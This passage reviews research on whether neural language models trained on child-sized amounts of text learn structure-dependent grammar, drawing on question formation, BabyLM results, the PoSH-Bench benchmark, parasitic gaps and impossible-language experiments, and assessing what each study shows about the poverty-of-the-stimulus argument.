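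If only yes/no questions count, there is almost no evidence. Brian MacWhinney found a single complex yes/no question of this sort in about three million utterances to children. At that rate, roughly a quarter of children who heard 4.3 million sentences would never hear one. So the answer depends largely on whether a child applies what she learns from *where* questions to yes/no questions. It also depends on the sample. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, whose training text mixes speech with subtitles and simple writing, report a figure of 0.22 per cent.

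### Can pairs of words do the work?

A child might avoid *the boy who watching* simply because she never hears *who* directly before *watching*. In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tested this idea with a bigram model, which records how often each word follows another. They trained it on speech to children and gave it pairs of questions, one correct and one formed by the linear rule. The model usually assigned the correct question the higher probability.

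To see how, compare *Is the girl who is tired eating lunch?* with *Is the girl who tired is eating lunch?* With invented probabilities, the parts that differ might look like this:

| Correct question | Probability | Linear rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *is* after *who* | 0.3 | *tired* after *who* | 0.00001 |
| *tired* after *is* | 0.002 | *is* after *tired* | 0.01 |
| *eating* after *tired* | 0.0001 | *eating* after *is* | 0.001 |

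Multiplying each column makes the correct question 600 times more probable, almost entirely because *is* so often follows *who*.

In 2008 Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed that this success depended on a coincidence in English. Parents constantly say *Who is that?* and *That is a dog*. The question word *who* and the pointing word *that* sound like the words that begin relative clauses, and the model counts them together. The model loses its advantage on questions like *Is the ball that Anna is kicking red?*, where *that* isn't next to *is*. It also wouldn't have this advantage in a language with different words for questions and relative clauses. We therefore can't tell from the model's choices whether it has learned the structure-dependent rule, though they do show that a learner can avoid a particular error for the wrong reasons.

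### A choice between kinds of grammar

Even without informative questions, the rest of the language might show that sentences consist of phrases. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested this in 2011 with a Bayesian learner whose prior favoured short grammars. They took adult speech to Adam, the boy whose questions Yang later studied, and replaced each word with its part of speech. They compared several kinds of grammar, including a plain list of sentence patterns, grammars that build a sentence word by word, and phrase-structure grammars, which build it from phrases inside other phrases.

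A list is the shortest description when there are few patterns. At 30 bits each, eight patterns take 240 bits, but 2,000 take 60,000. A phrase-structure grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it as a subject, as an object or after a preposition, while a word-by-word grammar has to describe it again in each position. If a description takes 40 bits and the phrase-structure grammar saves two repetitions, its prior is 2⁸⁰ times higher. On Adam's full input, the phrase-structure grammar had the highest posterior. It also allowed correctly formed complex yes/no questions, though the input contained none.

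McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) object in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* that both kinds of grammar were innately available to this learner. That is true, so Perfors and colleagues did not explain where phrase structure comes from. But they did show that a learner able to represent phrases doesn't need a built-in preference for them. If people can also represent such structure in other domains, the ability need not be specific to language.

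A second gap is that a language made up of phrases could still, in principle, have a question rule that depends on word order. The learner therefore needs some reason to assume that questions work like the rest of the language. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) call this assumption nontrivial in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*

Alternatively, the structure may come from meaning. Fitz and Chang (2017) trained a network to produce sentences from structured messages, which represent what the speaker wants to say. The network learned to produce complex yes/no questions without any examples of them, and it doubled auxiliaries about as often as children do. This leaves unexplained how a child comes to have thoughts with the right structure. But that structure would belong to thinking in general, which an empiricist can accept more easily than an innate rule of grammar.

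### Networks on invented English

McCoy and colleagues' 2018 experiment gave the learner neither kind of grammar. They trained 1,200 recurrent networks on small invented fragments of English, with sentences like *My walrus can giggle*. The networks learned to copy some sentences and to turn others into questions. All the questions in training fitted both rules. Sentences with a relative clause in the subject appeared in training only as sentences to copy. McCoy and colleagues then had the networks turn these sentences into questions and checked which auxiliary came first.

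They compared six network designs. Three nearly always produced the first auxiliary, and only one strongly favoured the main-clause auxiliary. That design combined a gated recurrent unit, a mechanism for updating the network's memory, with attention, which gives the network access to earlier stages of its reading while it produces the question. All six produced the main-clause auxiliary more often when the language had subject-verb agreement, an indirect cue to structure.

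The successful design could choose the right first word and still form the question incorrectly. Only 3 per cent of its outputs moved and deleted the right auxiliary. In 24 per cent, it moved the main-clause auxiliary to the front but deleted the one in the relative clause, as in *Could his newt who giggle could swim?* Crain and Nakayama never observed this error.

In 2020 McCoy and colleagues added a second task to test whether any network had a general preference for structure. The networks had to change *My zebra by the yaks swam* into the present tense. The structure-dependent rule makes the verb agree with *zebra* and gives *swims*, while a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, *yaks*, and gives *swim*. The researchers also built networks whose connections followed each sentence's tree, the diagram of how its words combine into phrases, instead of running word by word. The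 table gives the median share of structure-dependent answers for networks with gated recurrent units.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word, with the successful type of attention | 78% | 0% |
| Word by word, with phrases marked by brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Built on correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Built on trees of the wrong shape | 5% | 7% |

The attention network always followed the nearest noun in the tense task, so its success with questions evidently did not come from a general preference for structure. Only networks built on correct trees followed structure in both tasks. Their bias was soft, because they learned the linear question rule perfectly when the training examples required it.

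The result supports nativism less than it might seem to. A child born expecting phrases would still have to learn where English phrases begin and end, and trees of the wrong shape were almost useless. This fits Ambridge, Pine and Lieven's (2014) argument that innate grammatical knowledge may not make learning easier. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children could use intonation or meaning to find the right trees.

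### Networks on speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) replaced the invented sentences with real ones. They trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next word in about 8.5 million words of speech to North American children. This is slightly below the low end of the estimated 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by the age of three.

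For the test, they took statements such as *The dog who has seen a boy did try* and made six questions from each by putting a copy of either auxiliary at the front and deleting the first original auxiliary, the second or neither. A network's choice was the question it found most probable. The correct question, *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?*, was the networks' second-rarest choice. Their most common choice was *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?*, which begins with the wrong auxiliary but leaves the relative clause intact. Only 26 per cent of the recurrent networks' choices and 27 per cent of the transformers' fitted a fully structure-dependent rule, even counting those that doubled the main-clause auxiliary as children do.

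The question *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* does not follow the linear rule exactly, since that rule would also remove *has* from the relative clause. Every short stretch of the sentence sounds like English, and the mistake is noticeable only when one connects the first *has* with *try*. The networks may have learned which words tend to occur near each other without learning any general rule for questions.

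A second experiment trained networks on 10,870 real pairs of statements and questions, such as *You can spell your name* and *Can you spell your name?* On new pairs of the same kind, the networks put the right word first nearly every time. On sentences with a relative clause in the subject, they followed the linear rule more often than the structure-dependent one. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually put the same one first wherever it had appeared in the statement. Training them on the rest of the speech beforehand did not consistently help.

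Yedetore and colleagues take this failure as support for a structural bias, because networks of these two types predict text better than any other general learner. This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only two designs, both trained on text alone, without access to intonation, meaning or what speakers were looking at. Yedetore and colleagues acknowledge that some other general learner might succeed.

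### Longer training and a different objective

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers on the invented questions from 2020 and continued long after the networks had mastered the ordinary examples. Accuracy on the critical questions rose from under 40 per cent to nearly 90. They call this delayed switch to structure "structural grokking". It happened most often in networks of medium depth and seldom or never in very shallow or very deep ones.

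Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, identified another difference. Most earlier networks had been trained only to produce the question from the statement, whereas Murty and colleagues had trained theirs to predict every word of both. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and predicting every word was the only one that consistently led transformers to the structure-dependent rule. On English questions these networks averaged about 75 per cent, with some runs reaching 100. No other objective averaged above 60 per cent at any network size or shape tested. Predicting every word also worked for recurrent networks.

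A network that has to produce only the question can do well in training by moving the first auxiliary. If it has to predict all the words, representing phrases may help it predict other parts of the sentence enough to justify the added complexity. Ahuja and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating Perfors and colleagues' calculation on a simpler task. Transformers followed phrase structure when a phrase-structure grammar had the higher posterior for the training data, but not in a case where a linear grammar had the higher posterior. The transformers were not given two kinds of grammar to choose from, which removes part of the objection to the Bayesian study.

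The linear rule did not disappear, however. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that scored 30 per cent on the critical questions and switched off some of its components. Switching off one set left a network that scored 100 per cent, and switching off another left one that scored zero. They could recover both rules through most of the training, much as competing grammars coexist in Yang's variational learner. They could no longer find the linear rule when they added to the original 100,000 examples another 10,000 that fitted only the structure-dependent rule. These made up 9 per cent of the training data, over a hundred times the share that Legate and Yang found among Nina's questions.

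These networks show that general learners can reach the structure-dependent rule without direct evidence for it, so a strict version of the nativist claim is false. It is less clear whether they could do so from what children hear. In the 2018 training data, about a quarter of the examples had a relative clause in the subject, while sentences spoken to American children average five words. Ahuja and colleagues' networks also went through the same examples 24 times. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) traces much of the instability in such results to the training data. Yedetore and colleagues' networks were trained to predict every word, and they still failed on real speech. Murty and colleagues' result suggests that longer training might help such networks, but they did not study small amounts of data. Xiulin Yang and colleagues have since found that networks trained on ten million words score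 above chance across four phenomena, including questions, though children still learn more efficiently.

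## How much grammar can a neural network learn from a child's amount of language?

The networks that learned the structure-dependent question rule were trained on invented sentences, whereas children learn from ordinary speech and hear little of it by machine learning standards. Xiulin Yang and colleagues collect three estimates of how many words children hear by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) extend such estimates to the start of puberty and get a range of tens of millions to a hundred million words.

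Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, whereas a child might hear 30 million by age five. These models have learned a great deal of grammar, but their success doesn't show whether children need innate constraints, because the models get far more examples. If a construction occurs once in ten million words, the child will hear it about three times, while a model trained on a trillion words will encounter it 100,000 times. With that many examples, a learner can overcome almost any soft bias or do without a helpful one.

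### What would a successful network prove?

Nobody can raise a child without a suspected innate constraint, but researchers can train a network that lacks it. Warstadt and Bowman argue that a successful network of this kind can serve as an existence proof:

1. The network does not have the constraint.
2. It has no other advantage over a child that could make up for this.
3. It acquires the grammatical knowledge in question.
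4. Children therefore don't need the constraint to acquire that knowledge.

The conclusion is about what innate grammar children need, which may differ from what they have. Warstadt and Bowman point out that a child born with some piece of grammar would be better off than one who had to learn it, so evolution might have built in grammar that children could have learned.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have failed for lack of the constraint or for lack of a child's senses and conversations. To show that the constraint is necessary, researchers would need a network with every advantage a child has except that one. It is much easier to remove advantages from a network than to give it a child's experience, so Warstadt and Bowman think these experiments are better suited to refuting nativist claims than to supporting them.

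The second premise causes the most trouble in practice. Even with a small corpus, a network gets text already divided into words and punctuated, and it can hold hundreds of words in memory verbatim. A critic can always ask whether one of these advantages over a child explains the result, so each experiment has to address that question separately.

The first premise is also open to doubt, because these networks have soft biases that researchers don't fully understand. Even if one of these favoured phrases, a network's success would still be evidence against the need for a language-specific bias, as long as the bias towards phrases was also useful for learning other things.

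### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on roughly human amounts of text. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. As Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, about 29 million words of the standard 100-million-word corpus came from CHILDES, and the rest came from film subtitles, adult conversations, children's books and Simple English Wikipedia. Entrants may also use their own text.

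The main grammar test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 90 per cent of the time. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years of the challenge and related studies. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the highest BLiMP scores in the comparison, with 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million.

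So a network can learn much of the grammar in BLiMP from an amount of text that a child might hear. But it is doubtful whether GPT-BERT meets the second premise. Only about 19 per cent of its training text was transcribed speech, and two thirds came from educational web pages and AI-written texts. It also learned partly by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a child hears a sentence in order. Networks trained to fill in missing words generally outscore those that only predict the next word, such as GPT-2, which reached 75 per cent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words.

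Networks also benefit from repetition. The organisers found in 2024 that networks did better with more passes through their text, and from 2025 they limited entries to about ten passes. A child hears most sentences once. She may remember some of them, which is why the organisers originally allowed repetition, but ten passes through 100 million words is a billion words, which a child hearing ten million words a year would take a century to hear.

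Under the new limit, progress has been modest. In 2025 the best competition entry trained on 100 million words averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT model that the organisers trained for comparison. At 10 million words the winner led by one point, 58.3 to 57.3. Many teams tried to imitate development by ordering the text from simple to complex, but Bazin and colleagues note that ordering text by hand has not consistently helped. The entries that did well mostly changed the network's design or its training objective.

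*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In early May the best English BLiMP score on its leaderboard was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In September, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track. These scored between 67 and 73 per cent on BLiMP. Their ranking averages nine measures, including how well a network predicts human reading times, so an entry with better grammar could have placed lower.

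Some of the gains come from text that no child has access to. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a large language model summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. This helped their network score 11 points above its baseline and rank first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. The method is a sensible way to build a better small model, but it provides weaker evidence about children because the model that rewrote the text had learned from far more language than any child hears.

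The networks tried so far also may not be the best general learners for this amount of data. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) found that with 10 to 100 million words of training text, making a standard transformer bigger helps only up to a point. Beyond that, a bigger network fits its training text better but new text worse. They got better results from the same words by running the text through one layer many times instead of adding layers. At 100 million words, one such network beat a standard transformer ten times its size on BLiMP.

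### Four harder cases

BLiMP covers many patterns that children hear constantly, so it is not a good test of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which concerns patterns for which they hear little or no direct evidence. Xiulin Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, PoSH-Bench, from four of these:

- Questions: the network has to prefer *Will the man who did read the book leave?* to *Did the man who read the book will leave?*
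- Islands: these are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be linked into. English speakers say *Who did he trust after seeing Jack?* but not *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?*
- Binding: a word like *herself* has to refer to something in its own clause. *The boy said the girl likes herself* is fine, and *The boy said the girl likes himself* is not.
- *Wanna*: speakers can shorten *Who do you want to kiss?* to *Who do you wanna kiss?*, but they can't shorten *Who do you want to laugh?* in the same way, because *who* is the one laughing and belongs between *want* and *to*.

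The training corpora ranged from 10 to 100 million words. In those with up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. To remove direct evidence about questions and binding from one set of corpora, the researchers deleted every question with a relative clause attached to its subject and every sentence in which a word like *herself* followed two or more nouns or pronouns. These made up 0.22 and 0.067 per cent of sentences, respectively. Among 1,000 remaining candidates checked for each pattern, there were no informative questions and six informative binding sentences. The other two patterns had no direct examples to remove.

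They then trained GPT-2-style transformers, recurrent networks, and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Random guessing would score 50%.

| | 5-gram, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 100 million words, unfiltered |
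|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 81.5 |
| Questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 73.1 |
| *Wanna* | 77.4 | 77.7 | 92.1 |

The transformer trained on 10 million filtered words scored significantly above chance in all four categories. Xiulin Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence alone, and that this challenges the assumption that the input is too poor for such learning.

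Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. At 10 million words, the score for questions was 55.0 per cent with it and 55.7 without. The unfiltered corpus had about 1.4 million sentences, including up to 3,000 of the questions that the filter removes. The filter was deliberately too broad, so not all of these questions distinguish the two rules. Legate and Charles Yang argued with Pullum and Scholz over whether children hear enough such questions, but this learner did about as well without them.

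### Is "above chance" good enough?

With 500 to 1,500 pairs in each category, even a small advantage over chance can be statistically significant. A network would score 55.7 per cent if it chose correctly on about 11 per cent of the pairs and at random on the rest.

The 5-gram model's score is a more serious problem. In *Will the man who did read the book leave?*, the words *will* and *leave* are eight places apart, so a model that uses only the previous four words can't connect them. Nor does it represent phrases or clauses. Yet it scored 60.7 per cent on questions, five points more than the transformer, and on the unfiltered 100-million-word corpus it still led by 57.5 to 51.9. The two sentences in each pair must differ in short sequences of words that happen to favour the right answer, much as *who is* helped Reali and Christiansen's bigram model. The transformer's score of 55.7 per cent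 is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about main clauses.

The *wanna* result has the same weakness. The benchmark compares *When do you wanna laugh?* with *Who do you wanna laugh?*, and the 5-gram model covers all five words of each sentence, so it can score well just because *when* is the likelier first word. Its results were also erratic. After training on 50 million words, it scored 74.6 per cent with the filtered corpus and 5.8 per cent with the unfiltered one, although the two should differ in fewer than 0.3 per cent of their sentences. At 100 million words, the transformer scored 92.1 per cent, well above the 5-gram's 73.6 per cent with the same text, so it has probably learned something more. But it could have learned only that *laugh* doesn't take an object, which is enough to reject *who* without learning anything about contraction. Xiulin Yang and colleagues know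 of only one other computational study of *wanna*, by Kangsan Noh and Sanghoun Song (2026), who also tested BabyLM-style networks.

Islands and binding are better evidence, since the transformer clearly beat the 5-gram on both, but the averages combine very different scores. At 10 million filtered words, the transformer scored 93.7 per cent on pairs like *What did the girl see that he likes?* and *What did the girl see whether he likes?*, but 37.4 per cent on islands formed by a noun with a relative clause. The sentences in the first kind of pair differ by one word, and a network could pass by assigning a low probability to *see whether* in any sentence.

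For binding, the transformer trained on 100 million words scored 91.1 per cent on pairs like *The boy said the girl likes herself*, where matching the nearest noun gives the right answer. It scored 55.1 per cent on pairs like *The boy said the girl's dad likes himself*, where a speaker who knows the rule ignores *girl* because *dad* is the subject of the clause. The network has evidently learned that *herself* goes with a nearby female noun, but it hasn't reliably learned which noun the pronoun must match.

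The kind of text also mattered. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored between 58.7 and 61.0 per cent on questions, more than those trained on the child-oriented text at every size. (Xiulin Yang and colleagues state the opposite in their summary, but their category scores are clear.) Wikipedia's sentences average about 23 words, compared with seven or eight in the child-oriented text, so they probably contain many more embedded clauses. The same networks did much worse on *wanna*, which Wikipedia's writers hardly ever use.

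### How do children compare?

In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, children aged four and a half to six formed 80 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 38 per cent for younger children. In an experiment on binding by Yu-Chin Chien and Kenneth Wexler, children were correct 57.5 per cent of the time at about four and 89.4 per cent at about six. The transformer scored 51.9 per cent on the questions and 73.1 per cent on binding after training on 100 million words, which is more than any of the estimates of what children have heard by age five.

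Xiulin Yang and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers directly. The children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the networks chose between two sentences and could get half right by guessing. For questions, this difference probably makes the networks look better than they are. The wrong sentences in the benchmark's pairs are made by moving the first auxiliary, an error none of Crain and Nakayama's children made. If children could take the same test, even the younger group might get nearly all of it right.

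The networks also went through their text repeatedly. Xiulin Yang and colleagues allowed up to 1.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, over a hundred passes through the smallest corpus, but stopped training early if a network no longer improved on held-out text. So the transformers had more repetition than children, and in the largest condition more text, and still learned less about questions.

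### Gaps that rescue other gaps

A fairer test for islands has to separate knowledge of the island from a bias against particular words. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) used such a test. Linguists call the question word a filler and the empty place where it belongs a gap, so in *I know who you talked with yesterday*, the filler is *who* and the gap comes after *with*. A filler should make a learner expect a gap later in the sentence, but not inside an island. The test measures how much the filler raises the probability a network assigns to a gap in each place, which cancels out any general bias against a word like *whether*. Wilcox and colleagues found that networks showed the expected pattern, and took this as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for islands.

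Those networks had mostly learned from more text than a child hears. According to Xiulin Yang and colleagues, Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text and tested them more strictly than PoSH-Bench does. These models failed to learn the islands that begin with words like *whether* and *after*, the two kinds on which the PoSH-Bench transformers did best.

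Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, object that Wilcox and colleagues tested only the simple cases. A gap inside an island is sometimes acceptable if there is a second gap elsewhere. In these examples a line marks each gap:

- Not acceptable: *I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon.*
- Acceptable: *I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon.*

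Linguists call the gap inside the island a parasitic gap, because it depends on the other one. Gaps in phrases joined by *and* can depend on each other in a similar way. The sentence *I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon* is acceptable, but it becomes unacceptable if *you* fills the second gap. A child who knew only that islands forbid gaps would wrongly reject the acceptable sentences, and she is unlikely to hear many of them.

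Lan and colleagues tested seven networks, trained on between about ten months' worth of speech to children and the equivalent of tens of thousands of years' worth. They compared each network's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the next word's probability) for *soon* and *you* at the point where the sentences diverge. Over 8,064 variations of the parasitic-gap sentences, GPT-3 preferred the grammatical continuation 40.9 per cent of the time, and no other network exceeded 18.1 per cent. On the sentences with *and*, GPT-3 reached 71.6 per cent and the next best network 30.1 per cent.

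All these scores except GPT-3's 71.6 per cent are below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and most are far below it. This suggests that they reflect something other than grammar, such as *you* being a very common word and *annoy* usually having an object. So Lan and colleagues also checked whether a filler at least increased the networks' preference for the gap, compared with a sentence without a filler. They still found no sign that the networks had learned even an approximation of the pattern.

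Lan and colleagues addressed the objection, which a defender of general learning could raise, that these networks are simply poor learners of rare patterns. They retrained one network on text to which they had added examples of both constructions, and it improved considerably. That network could therefore learn something close to the pattern but had lacked the evidence to do so. They tentatively conclude that natural input is too poor for a learner without relevant biases.

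The retraining is a good control, but it shows only that this network needs more examples than ordinary text provides. Another general learner might need fewer. The argument also depends on children mastering these sentences from the input they get. If they do so only in their teens, they may have heard a hundred million words by then. Lan and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the missing bias would be specific to language. An empiricist can therefore accept their result as evidence that people bring something to the task that these networks lack.

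Bazin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole research programme. They reject the claim that language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because models trained on a child's amount of text do not consistently reach human scores and do worst on the patterns the argument is about. They add that the models have not shown Universal Grammar to be necessary either.

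Bazin and colleagues are less convincing when they note that child-directed speech doesn't consistently help networks and infer that children and networks learn differently. That would follow only if children depended on such speech, and they themselves cite a study of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little of it.

### What text leaves out

A child hears pitch, rhythm and pauses, which often mark where phrases begin and end. Punctuation gives a network trained on text some of the same information, so it isn't obvious whether the child or the network has the advantage. Networks find it harder to learn from sound alone than from text. Warstadt and Bowman report that in 2022 the best network trained on audio scored 58 per cent on a spoken version of BLiMP, compared with more than 79 per cent for networks trained on 100 million words of text.

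Children can also see what people are talking about. The BabyLM organisers ran a track for networks trained on both pictures and text, but no entry beat the organisers' baselines. Charpentier and colleagues think the way the track supplied images limited what entrants could do, which may explain the result. Blind children acquire language, so sight can't be essential, though they still have touch, hearing and people who respond to them.

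The organisers also added a track in which networks learned through interaction. In the winning 2025 entry, a small network wrote story endings and a larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. No entry in this track did better than networks that learned from text alone. But such scores are a poor substitute for the feedback children get, such as when a parent hands over the wrong toy because the child's request was unclear.

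Meaning may matter more than pictures or scores. Fitz and Chang's network learned to form complex questions by starting from meaning, and Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024) found that training transformers on what sentences mean made them more likely to follow grammatical structure. Neither experiment used a child's real input, and in both the researchers supplied the meanings, which a child has to work out. Tomasello argues that children do this by reading other people's intentions, which a network trained only to predict text has no chance to do. A usage-based theorist would expect such networks to need more language than children do. A nativist expects the same for a different reason, so the gap between children and networks doesn't show which theory is right.

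## Do neural networks find impossible languages harder to learn?

A network can differ from a child by learning too much as well as too little. One of Pinker and Prince's objections to the 1986 past-tense network was that it could have learned to form past tenses by reversing the verb, which no human language does. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull similarly called ChatGPT and programs like it "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

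To test whether neural networks share children's learning biases, researchers train them on impossible languages, which are invented languages that break patterns thought to hold in every human language. If children's biases explain why nobody speaks such languages, a learner with the same biases should find them harder than real languages, and a network that learns both equally easily lacks those biases. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because a network might struggle for reasons unrelated to why humans would.

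It is also unclear which languages are impossible. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) accept that no known language has rules based on counting words, but point out that linguists have no solid theory of what human grammar excludes. Most experiments therefore use extreme cases.

### Reversed endings and repeated words

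Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained recurrent networks on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, altered in one of three ways. In each sentence they inserted a marker at a random point and changed what followed:

- Reversed: the rest of the sentence runs backwards, so *The man whose dog barks likes apples* might become *The man whose dog*, the marker, and then *apples likes barks*.
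- Repeated: a random word appears 23 times before the sentence continues.
- Shuffled vocabulary: a fixed random code replaces each remaining word with another, so that *barks likes apples* becomes *and copy Simpson*.

They then tested whether the networks expected a singular or a plural verb. For the repeated version, they repeated the wrong form of the verb, so the network had to expect *barks* after *The dog* and 23 copies of *bark*.

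The networks were right 79.3 per cent of the time on both ordinary English and English with reversed endings, 75.6 per cent with shuffled vocabulary and 73.2 per cent with repeated words. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

The result for reversed endings is striking, but the experiment could have missed a moderate bias. The six-point drop for repeated words is slightly larger than its standard error of about five, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of that size. The networks had also been trained on their text 40 times before the test, and by then the effect of a soft bias might have disappeared.

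### How quickly does GPT-2 learn?

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, therefore tracked networks throughout training. They rewrote the BabyLM corpus of about 100 million words according to various rules, and trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version, five per language. The table applies some of the rules to *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*. (Most of the rules actually move tokens, not whole words.)

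| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | The sentence runs backwards | *bookshelf messy very his cleans He* |
| Even-odd | Every other word, then the ones left out | *He his messy cleans very bookshelf* |
| Local shuffle | One fixed reordering within each group of 3, 5 or 10 | *his He cleans bookshelf very messy* |
| Shuffle by length | One fixed random order for each sentence length | *messy He bookshelf his cleans very* |
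| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Any order |
| Word hop | The verb's ending becomes a marker (S or P) four words later | *He clean his very messy bookshelf* S |

They measured learning by perplexity on 10,000 new sentences:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits)

A perplexity of 20 means the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The faster perplexity falls, the faster the network is learning.

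Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity of the shuffle group throughout training. Random shuffling was hardest, then shuffling by length, then local shuffling, which was harder with larger groups. Reversal made much less difference, and the hop languages were only slightly harder than a version with the marker right after the verb. But when Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone, the networks predicted them less well when doing so required counting four words than when the marker came right after the verb.

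The result for random shuffling is not evidence for or against bias, because shuffling adds randomness that no learner could predict. Ten different words can appear in 3.6 million orders, so shuffling them can add as much as 22 bits. A reversible rule adds none, because each English sentence has exactly one counterpart. A learner that knew English and the rule perfectly would have the same perplexity on English and on the altered language, so any gap must come from the learner.

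### Words that predict each other

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the networks' bias is related to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. This fits their results well, since shuffling within groups of ten separates related words more than shuffling within groups of three, while reversing a sentence leaves all the distances unchanged. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) also found that both transformers and recurrent networks had more difficulty learning a language when the preceding few symbols revealed less about the next one.

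McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated the effect with artificial languages of six symbols. In one language, symbols from three independent sequences alternate, so each symbol depends on the one three places back, and the two in between carry no information about it. A control language contains the same sequences laid end to end. The researchers interleaved two to nine sequences in this way and trained GPT-2 networks on each language.

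Every network came within 1 per cent of the best possible score, but the interleaved languages took longer to learn, and the delay generally grew with the number of sequences. So at least in these simple languages, the bias affected how fast the networks learned and not what they could learn.

This bias is surprising in a transformer, which has direct access to every earlier word. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that it comes from predicting words in order. A network they trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls, though its design also differed from GPT-2's in other ways. People also hear words in order, and their memory of earlier words fades, so they may share a locality bias with GPT-2, but such a bias is not specific to language.

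### Does the result hold outside English?

*Anything Goes?* (Xiulin Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with reversed and shuffled versions of 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences, which total about 10 million words in English. In 11 of the languages, models had lower average perplexity on the real version than on every altered version at every point checked. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. In a few languages, such as French and Portuguese, the gaps shrank as training went on, as expected if the bias mainly affects the speed of learning.

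Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. In most cases the learning curves nearly coincided. The real language was easier on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

That count includes two rules that a locality bias would hardly make harder to learn. Ziv and colleagues' full reversal keeps all distances the same, and another of their rules only swaps the first and third tokens of each sentence. The real language was easier in only two of nine cases for each of these rules, compared with 24 of 36 for the other four combined. But one of those four is a shuffle by length, which should have been much harder than the real language if the earlier results were general, so the studies do conflict.

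Technical choices may explain the difference. Ziv and colleagues divided text at spaces instead of using ready-made tokenisers, and they did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They reply that if learning curves are to explain why human languages look as they do, the pattern should not disappear when such settings change. That is a fair demand, and until someone varies these settings one at a time, claims that neural networks in general have such a bias should be cautious.

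### Is Russian harder than scrambled English?

Both groups also compared all the real languages with all the impossible ones. Xiulin Yang and colleagues found that Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. Ziv and colleagues found that each real language clustered with its own altered versions, and concluded that GPT-2 does not consistently separate possible languages from impossible ones.

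However, perplexity is a poor way to compare languages, because it is an average per token. Suppose a sentence and its translation each have a total surprisal of 40 bits. If a tokeniser divides the first into 8 tokens, its surprisal is 5 bits per token and its perplexity is 32. If it divides the second into 10 tokens, its surprisal is 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16. The second language looks twice as easy, although both sentences were equally predictable to the network.

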